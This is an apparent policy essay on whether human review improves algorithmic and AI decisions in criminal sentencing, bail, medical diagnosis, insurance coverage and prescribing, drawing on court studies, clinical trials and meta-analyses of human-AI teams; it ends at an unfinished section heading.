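Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and expected violent offenders to serve longer. To free up beds, it aimed to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people who had committed drug, theft or fraud offences and would otherwise face prison or jail. If the score fell below a cutoff, the judge saw the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked on the cover sheet.

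Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below and just above the cutoff, who were alike in almost everything except the recommendation. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people who received it avoided incarceration.

After the tool was introduced, neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence for nonviolent offenders changed relative to a control group of offenders who were not eligible for a score. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores but offset this with longer sentences for people with high scores. If this had imprisoned the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

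Judges departed from the tool's recommendations largely because they did not want to incarcerate young defendants. Use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%, both relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, these increases were 15 points and 53%. The final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found that the tool's use led to no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young defendants.

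The 2019 paper found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities widened in the courts that responded most to it. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often showed leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions that also found racial bias, as well as much less jail time for low-risk offenders. That drop is compatible with the earlier finding of no overall change, because jail time can fall for low-risk offenders while rising for others.

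The tool for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended range, and people just above a cutoff got sentences 34% longer than people just below it. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a rape may face public anger, and can point to an official form in defense of the decision.

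### Bail is a different decision

A person awaiting trial is not yet due any punishment, so the judge doesn't have to consider what they deserve and mainly has to predict what they will do. Risk scores should be most likely to help with this kind of decision.

In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores and recommended release without money bail for most defendants. The share of defendants released before trial rose 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations.

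The economist Alex Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains that Kentucky had scored defendants since 1976, so judges could already see each defendant's risk when the reform added a recommendation in 2011. Albright compared cases on either side of the score at which the recommendation changed, before and after the reform. For defendants near that score, a recommendation of lenient bail made judges at least 40% more likely to grant it. Since the prediction was not new, the likely explanation is again that judges face less blame for a mistake if the official advice was to release.

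In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. The judges received cases more or less at random, so differences in results came from the judges and not from the defendants. They report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic details.

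In the one randomised trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose whether the judge in each of 1,891 cases would see the defendant's Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it made little difference to judges' decisions and did not clearly improve them. A later analysis compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, the tool was wrong more often and recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

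The algorithm outperformed most judges' overrides in one study, but judges did better than the algorithm in the other. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the tools and courts were different and officials choose how high a score has to be before the form recommends bail. A court cannot assume that either the judge or the tool is safer without testing both on its own cases.

### The case against judges

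A defendant's sentence can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. In a 1974 experiment, 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same case files and proposed sentences. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years in prison plus a $65,000 fine.

Some of this variation reflects honest disagreement about punishment, but some has no defence at all. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recalls a well-known experiment in which legal professionals threw two dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. The experimenters had loaded the dice. People who threw a high total gave about eight months on average, and people who threw a low one about five. In Louisiana, judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team suffered an upset loss, according to research cited in *Generative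 Gap Filling* (2026). (A more famous claim, that parole boards grow harsher as lunch approaches, is in doubt, because the order of cases was probably not random.)

Judges can be consistent in their own rulings and still differ from one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision rules to one judge's past rulings. The rules mispredicted about 6% of that judge's rulings but made far more errors on those of two colleagues. Strict bail judges also do not seem to be better at spotting danger. According to *Man and machine*, the extra people they jail come from the whole range of risk, including the lowest.

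Stevenson and Doleac cite a policy simulation which estimated that letting an algorithm decide who is jailed before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. They think such figures are too high, because the simulations count every departure from the algorithm's prediction as a mistake. Some departures are deliberate, such as judges' leniency towards young defendants in Virginia. This can justify a lighter sentence for a 19-year-old, but not decisions influenced by dice or football.

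### Language models on the bench

A risk tool only produces a score, whereas a language model can read the briefs, apply a precedent and write a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that the 31 federal judges had decided. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the precedent favoured or opposed conviction. They ran the model 25 times on each version.

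GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. Every judge upheld it for the unsympathetic defendant, but only 40% did for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o behaved much more like the 91 law students who had taken the same test. Both followed precedent and ignored sympathy. However, only a handful of judges saw each version, and repeated runs of one model can't be treated as decisions by independent judges. GPT-4o also had to work from its own summaries of the longest documents, because the trial judgment was about 164,000 words.

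Posner and Saran's second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case and a newer model. GPT-5 decided which of two states' laws applied to a car accident, a question that 61 federal judges had already answered. Under Nebraska law the injured passenger would get $750,000 for pain and similar harm, while Kansas capped the award at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, while the judges were right 52% of the time.

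The judges' mistakes had a pattern. The law called for the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. Where a flexible legal standard pointed to the cap and the victim was sympathetic, only 18% applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap unjust and found a way around it. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, so the judges were not alone in this view. Each of these decisions counts as an error in the experiment, though a victim limited to $250,000 for a lifetime of injury might disagree.

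Unlike those two experiments, *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested how models choose a sentence, using Chinese criminal cases. It varied 65 details that should not affect punishment and checked whether the number of months changed. In one analysis, 24 of the details shifted the sentences from the Chinese model GLM-4, and 32 shifted those from Qwen2.5 72B. Some of these effects could be due to chance, and both models date from 2024. Still, choosing a number of years within the wide range the law allows is evidently a different skill from following precedent on a yes-or-no question.

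Consistency is the best argument for a machine judge, but models are not always consistent. *Silicon Formalism* cites tests in which some models changed their answer to the same legal question in up to half of cases, even on settings meant to remove randomness. *Generative Gap Filling* found that, on questions of interpretation, different models tend to agree with one another more than people do. That agreement favors equal treatment, but it also means that a mistake would recur in every courtroom and that an appeal to a second model might repeat it. Disagreements among human judges are unfair to individual defendants, but higher courts also learn from them when a rule is producing bad results.

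Posner doubts that language models will replace judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture he gave in April. The simulation from Virginia suggests that a judge there who always followed the rules would imprison fewer people overall but more young people. A legislature could prevent that increase among the young by making youth a ground for leniency in the rules, and a machine could then apply it more evenly than judges do. Until lawmakers notice such a gap, the defendants affected by it need a judge with the power to depart from the rules, and the right to appeal when the judge uses that power badly.

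## Critical healthcare and the clinician's decision

Unlike judgments about what punishment an offender deserves, most medical decisions can be checked against what happens to the patient. Researchers can therefore measure whether a clinician makes a machine's decisions better or worse. The rules differ for diagnosis and treatment, emergency triage, and insurance coverage. The clearest requirements for a human decision apply to insurers.

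### Diagnosis and treatment

American states let only licensed people practise medicine, which in effect keeps most diagnosis and prescribing in human hands. Federal law takes another approach. It uses the clinician's ability to check a piece of software to help decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 statute, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

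- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to health professionals and not to patients;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, the agency will regulate it. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings, so makers of such software still can't be sure whether the FDA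 will regulate it.

Software that fails a condition must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include proof that it is safe and effective, but it does not need a doctor to approve its output. American law thus treats a clinician's check and a regulator's check partly as substitutes. This is reasonable only if clinicians actually check the software's output.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by the harm a wrong decision could do, even when a doctor makes the decision. If an error could cause death or an irreversible decline in health, the software goes into class III, the strictest. Closed-loop devices, which measure the patient and adjust treatment by themselves, are also in class III. The regulation allows such devices, but their makers need strong evidence and approval from an independent body.

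Illinois has gone further for therapy, and since August 2025 has barred anyone from offering it through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. People in Illinois can still talk to a general chatbot about their depression, so the law mainly controls what companies may sell as therapy.

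### Who is seen first

American hospitals with emergency departments must give everyone who comes for treatment a medical screening examination, and federal regulations require a qualified individual to carry it out. Ranking patients by urgency does not count as that examination, so software could decide the order in which patients are seen but could not send anyone home. By the FDA's reasoning, a triage tool that advises a nurse while an emergency patient waits is probably a medical device. The EU's AI Act classifies such tools as high-risk.

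Having a clinician respond to each alert does not make up for poor software, because the clinician may notice false alarms but gets no alert for the cases the software misses. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

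Software can save time without taking over the decision. In a trial at four stroke centres, a program looked for blocked brain arteries on scans and messaged the team when it found one. Among 243 treated patients, the alerts shortened the wait for clot removal by about 11 minutes. Doctors still decided whether to operate, but the program could alert the team before any of them had opened the scan.

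Language models may be able to do more at triage. Harvard researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, M3 Global Research reports. According to Digital Health Insights, the model did well compared with doctors at triage, when the charts contained the least information, and their results converged as more information came in. But the model worked from notes that staff had already written, and it is easier to score a likely diagnosis than a decision about which of two patients should wait.

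### Refusing to pay

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software to review requests for care, but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The decision must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about similar patients. The law does not cover the self-funded plans that many large American employers offer their staff, because federal law governs those plans.

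Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has a similar rule for its privately run Medicare Advantage plans. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the refusal. In February 2024 Medicare's administrators told plans that an algorithm may assist with coverage decisions, but that its prediction of when a patient will be ready to leave a nursing home is not enough to end payment. Medicare itself has since started using AI to screen some requests for coverage in six states. Clinicians must confirm any refusal, but the contractors that do the screening earn a share of what they save Medicare.

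None of these rules sets a minimum time for the review. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software called PxDx compared the test on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors refused the mismatched claims in batches.

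Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that the software sped up payment for common, cheap tests, and that it denied nobody care because the review came after the treatment. The last point is true, though a patient could still get the bill. If a refusal only requires comparing two codes, a doctor's review adds nothing, however long the doctor spends on it. Cigna could send such refusals automatically, tell patients so, and use its doctors for appeals and for care that patients have not yet received. This would be more honest than having doctors sign the refusals, because patients may take a signature to mean that a doctor has weighed their case.

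The dispute over nH Predict is mainly about pressure to follow the software's predictions. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used it to estimate how long elderly patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital. Families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying on the dates the software predicted, against the advice of the patients' own doctors. The news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth replies that the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that its physicians, not the tool, decide coverage using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

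The families claim in their complaint that the software has a 90% error rate, a figure based on refusals that patients appealed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to do so, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong. The low number of appeals is also a problem, because an 85-year-old who has just broken a hip may not be able to fight an insurer or pay for a month of care while waiting.

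If the allegations are right, UnitedHealth's reviewers may have had time to disagree with the software but little real authority to do so, while Cigna's doctors had the authority but no time. Both companies would comply on paper with a rule that only requires a physician to make the decision.

### Machines that treat without asking

Some machines already treat people without anyone approving each treatment, and hardly anyone objects. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart. If the heart falls into a rhythm that pumps no blood, the device shocks it, usually within 10 to 20 seconds. The patient is unconscious by then and has only minutes before brain damage begins, so waiting for a doctor to approve the shock would risk the harm the device is meant to prevent.

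Doctors exercise their control earlier, when they choose the patient and the heart rate that triggers treatment. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, raising the trigger to 200 beats a minute cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about 79% and the risk of death by about half, compared with conventional settings.

Automated insulin delivery also leaves people to choose the settings. A sensor measures glucose about every five minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Most systems still need the user to enter meals, but overnight the user is asleep and often nobody is watching. Too much insulin can kill, and so can sleeping through a dangerous glucose low. A parent who gets up at 3 a.m. checks once a night, while the sensor takes nearly a hundred readings. Those readings also show within the hour whether the last adjustment was a mistake.

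In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. In a trial with 900 participants, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, according to Sánchez.

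Suppose 1,000 people take this test and 100 of them have the disease. The software will detect 87 cases, miss 13, and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. The specialist corrects those 84 mistakes, but nobody checks the 13 people who were wrongly cleared. Missing them would be intolerable in a test for a heart attack, but it is tolerable here because the disease usually develops slowly, the test is annual, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination.

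### Utah's prescription pilot

Prescribing is legally reserved for clinicians, so Utah had to relax its rules to let software do part of it. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, a system from Doctronic may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The original prescription must come from a licensed professional. The software gathers information from the patient, checks for interactions with other drugs, and either recommends a renewal for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

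In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the software's decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. If that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor also reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves roughly two renewals per 100 requests that neither doctor thought justified. The software referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought nearly a third of those referrals were too cautious.

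These numbers are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called in April for its immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board.

In later phases doctors will check a 10% sample of cases, and then a random sample. Sampling shows how often the software is wrong but doesn't protect patients outside the sample. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists a planned review of the first 250 patients among the safeguards, but that is too few to rule out rare dangerous renewals. If doctors found none among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05).

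### Do the reasons hold up?

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would share his reaction, but it does not show which decisions need a doctor.

The risk of death or permanent injury is the most obvious reason to require a clinician's decision, and it is a good reason when waiting is fairly safe, as it is before elective surgery. When waiting is the greater danger, as it is in cardiac arrest, the same risk is a reason to treat the patient without a clinician, which is why automated defibrillators exist.

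Consent gives even less support to a general rule. A patient can agree to a defibrillator or an insulin pump after a doctor has explained it, and that consent covers thousands of later decisions by the machine. Illinois overrides consent by preventing even informed adults from buying therapy from an AI. The state can defend this as protection for people in crisis, who may not be able to judge what they are buying, but the argument is weak for someone who wants help with a fear of flying. An insurer's refusal is different because patients have not meaningfully agreed to it.

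A clinician's duty of care is to treat patients competently, which may require using the machine if the machine is better. This duty also includes noticing when a patient has not come back or is too confused to follow instructions, which few of the systems described here attempt. This supports giving each patient a clinician who is responsible for their care as a whole, but it does not require that clinician to approve every dose.

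Liability law is unsettled. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Patients need someone to sue, but that can be the hospital or the manufacturer. Holding the nearest doctor liable by default risks creating the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

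The strongest argument for requiring a clinician's decision is that the software may lack relevant information. A chart may not record that a patient has stopped taking a drug because of the cost, or looks much worse than yesterday. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's software should need access to patients' existing health records, and compared this with how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. That comparison is the right one, because a busy doctor who renews a prescription from a one-line request may know less than software that has just asked the patient 20 questions. The argument is therefore much stronger for requiring a clinician who examines or talks to the patient than for requiring one who only reads the same screen as the software.

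### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of clinicians with AI, MASAI, tested a system with less human involvement. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to that system or to one in which software scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas, and used the score to assign one or two radiologists.

With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% fewer readings. Radiologists can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without,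 a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance for counting the software as no worse, but the trial did not prove that the software reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without, with no increase in false alarms.

MASAI is strong evidence against requiring two human readers for every scan. It did not test whether scans can go without a human reader, because at least one radiologist read each scan in both groups.

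### Doctors with language models

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases based on real patients, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. Access to the model made almost no difference, yet GPT-4 working alone did much better than either group. Three other trials also gave doctors help from a language model:

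- Goh's group gave 92 physicians five cases about how to manage a patient's treatment, in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians use a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs and pointed out disagreements.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease before and after they saw answers with citations from a system called CORA.

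| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh's group, management | Baseline | 6.5 points higher | About the same as doctors with it |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if second | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the paper's counts) |

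The other three trials show that doctors can benefit from a language model, especially when someone has designed how they use it. Doctors with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in any of the four trials. The first result is imprecise, because GPT-4's 92% comes from three runs on six cases, and its advantage over doctors with ordinary resources could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. All four trials used models that are now old and written questions that already included the relevant facts.

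CORA's citations made doctors more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The samples are small, but the results cast doubt on the FDA's assumption that showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation lets them judge it independently.

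*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya, where clinical officers provide much of the primary care. The trial randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without the language model GPT-4o, which read their notes during the consultation and showed a red alert for serious concerns. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

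An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions about the advice unjustified. The officers kept better notes and planned treatment better with the model, but patients did not measurably benefit. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, draws on decades of research into healthcare quality to urge caution about AI, with this kind of gap between better clinical work and patient benefit in mind.

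### Skills that fade

A clinician can take over from a failing machine only if they can still do the work themselves. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In one trial with 685 patients, software that highlights adenomas on screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%.

In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and some in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since the researchers did not assign doctors at random and the patients or the season may have differed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may instead have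 become less attentive without the prompts.

If the effect is real, a rule that keeps a doctor in the room as a backup will protect patients less each year. Hospitals could schedule some procedures without the software and track the results. The patients in those procedures should at least know that they are getting a less sensitive examination so that future patients have better doctors.

### When a required clinician makes care worse

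In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that having a doctor correct a superior AI is likely to worsen the AI's performance. They predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They relied partly on a meta-analysis of people working with AI, and on evidence that experts are especially likely to override algorithms. One co-author runs a company that offers AI-based care, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

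Their explanation is plausible and fits the trials that used written cases. A doctor who cannot tell the machine's good advice from its bad will reject some of both. But most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay concedes. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but poor at listing possible diagnoses early on, when a doctor decides which tests to order.

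The essay makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Even there, radiologists can trust AI too little or too much. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard told the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that, in a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI help brought no average improvement because they gave its output too little weight. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

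Rajpurkar proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about on its own, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. This would save time and avoid some bad overrides, provided the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A law requiring a clinician to approve every reading would forbid this arrangement.

Requiring a clinician is most likely to do harm when the task is narrow, the machine has proved better on real patients, and the clinician has no information of their own or takes too long to arrive. Insulin dosing may already fit this description. In a small 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those receiving ordinary care took more than 56. Few other trials on real patients have compared a machine acting alone with a clinician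 who can overrule it. Neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial made that comparison, and without it a legislature cannot know whether a human check in those settings protects or harms patients.

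## Whether human control works in practice

A human check reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision, corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 3% of the 950 right decisions. That removes 30 errors and adds 28 or 29, so the 1,000 reviews reduce the total by only one or two.

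The same calculation works for any system and reviewer:

share of decisions wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

If e is the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and r is the share of right decisions the reviewer reverses, then review reduces errors only when e is greater than r/(c + r). For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and reverses 3% of right decisions, that threshold is 0.03/0.63, or 4.8%. If the system's error rate is lower than that, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

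| Errors left per 1,000 decisions | System gets 200 wrong | System gets 50 wrong | System gets 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewer (corrects 30%, wrongly reverses 4%) | 172 | 73 | 47 |
| Middling reviewer (60%, 3%) | 104 | 48 | 34 |
| Strong reviewer (80%, 2%) | 56 | 29 | 22 |

Even the weak reviewer is worth having when the system is bad. The strong reviewer cuts a system's errors by two-fifths when it gets 50 wrong, but more than doubles them when it gets only 10 wrong. A law that requires review of a poor tool today may therefore cause extra errors in five years, if the tool improves and the reviewers don't.

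A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who comes to trust the machine completely never changes its decisions, so human review has no effect and the errors stay at 10.

The table also treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the system recommends strikes and the person can only refuse them, the middling reviewer prevents 30 of the 50 unlawful strikes but also blocks 28 or 29 lawful ones. Most people would accept that trade, because an army can usually attack a tank later but cannot undo a strike on a bus. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who can only overturn an insurer's refusals. In sentencing and triage, a wrong reversal can hurt someone as badly as the error it was meant to prevent, so the plain count is a better guide there.

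### Green's case against oversight rules

Most laws that mandate a human check do not require any of these numbers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from its output, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these three kinds of policy requires.

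Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores would have led to release. Explaining a system's output can make people trust it more when it is wrong, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine's work.

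Green also argues that an ineffective check does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. The agency keeps the tool, and a junior official takes the blame for its mistakes. He gives the example of *Loomis*, where the court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the weaknesses of COMPAS. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only inform a sentence the judge would have passed anyway, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If an agency expects its staff to override a tool often, it should repair the tool or stop using it.

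Under his proposal, an agency would have to show in writing, before adopting a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. He does not want governments to let the tools run without human review.

But people sometimes do catch the errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the screeners were less likely to follow the faulty scores than the correct ones. Green mentions the study but gives it too little weight. The screeners could see the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them some way of telling that a score was wrong.

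Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), arguing that catching errors is only one of the jobs a law may give a person. Others include giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking over when the system fails, and slowing a process down. Someone who is poor at spotting errors may still do these well, and a defendant may value being heard by a judge for reasons unrelated to error rates. This answers Green where a law rests on dignity or fairness, but it does not support a rule that lawmakers justified as a safeguard against mistakes, as they did with much of the EU AI Act.

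Green's own proposal also has a gap. Approval in advance deals with flaws that affect many cases, but not with a fact that nobody entered in one case, such as an injury that has left a burglar unable to walk. His demand for evidence is still sound, and a government could adopt it without giving up individual review.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

The broadest evidence on whether human control works comes from experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To average results from different tasks, it expresses each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

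People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The pair outperformed both by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

Two tasks from a single study show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people added more errors to the AI's answers than they corrected. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

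Those experiments mostly used older AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a self-updating version for generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers, nearly all new. The pattern is much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

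The older of the two analyses found that explanations made no significant difference, but in the newer one, people gained more from AI that explained its output. The papers in the newer analysis were not designed to test this, and other features of their experiments may account for the larger gain. Neither result shows that explanations help people reject bad advice, and in the trial of CORA, the dermatology system, citations made people less likely to reject it.

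Choosing the better of two measured scores slightly overstates the better one when the two are close. The experiments also differ so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one court or hospital, and most measure overall accuracy, which does not test the case for a veto over strikes or refusals. The averages still undermine the assumption that adding a person to a more accurate machine must make it safer. The trials of doctors using language models also undermine it, while the studies of bail judges are split.

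### The Patriot and the cadets

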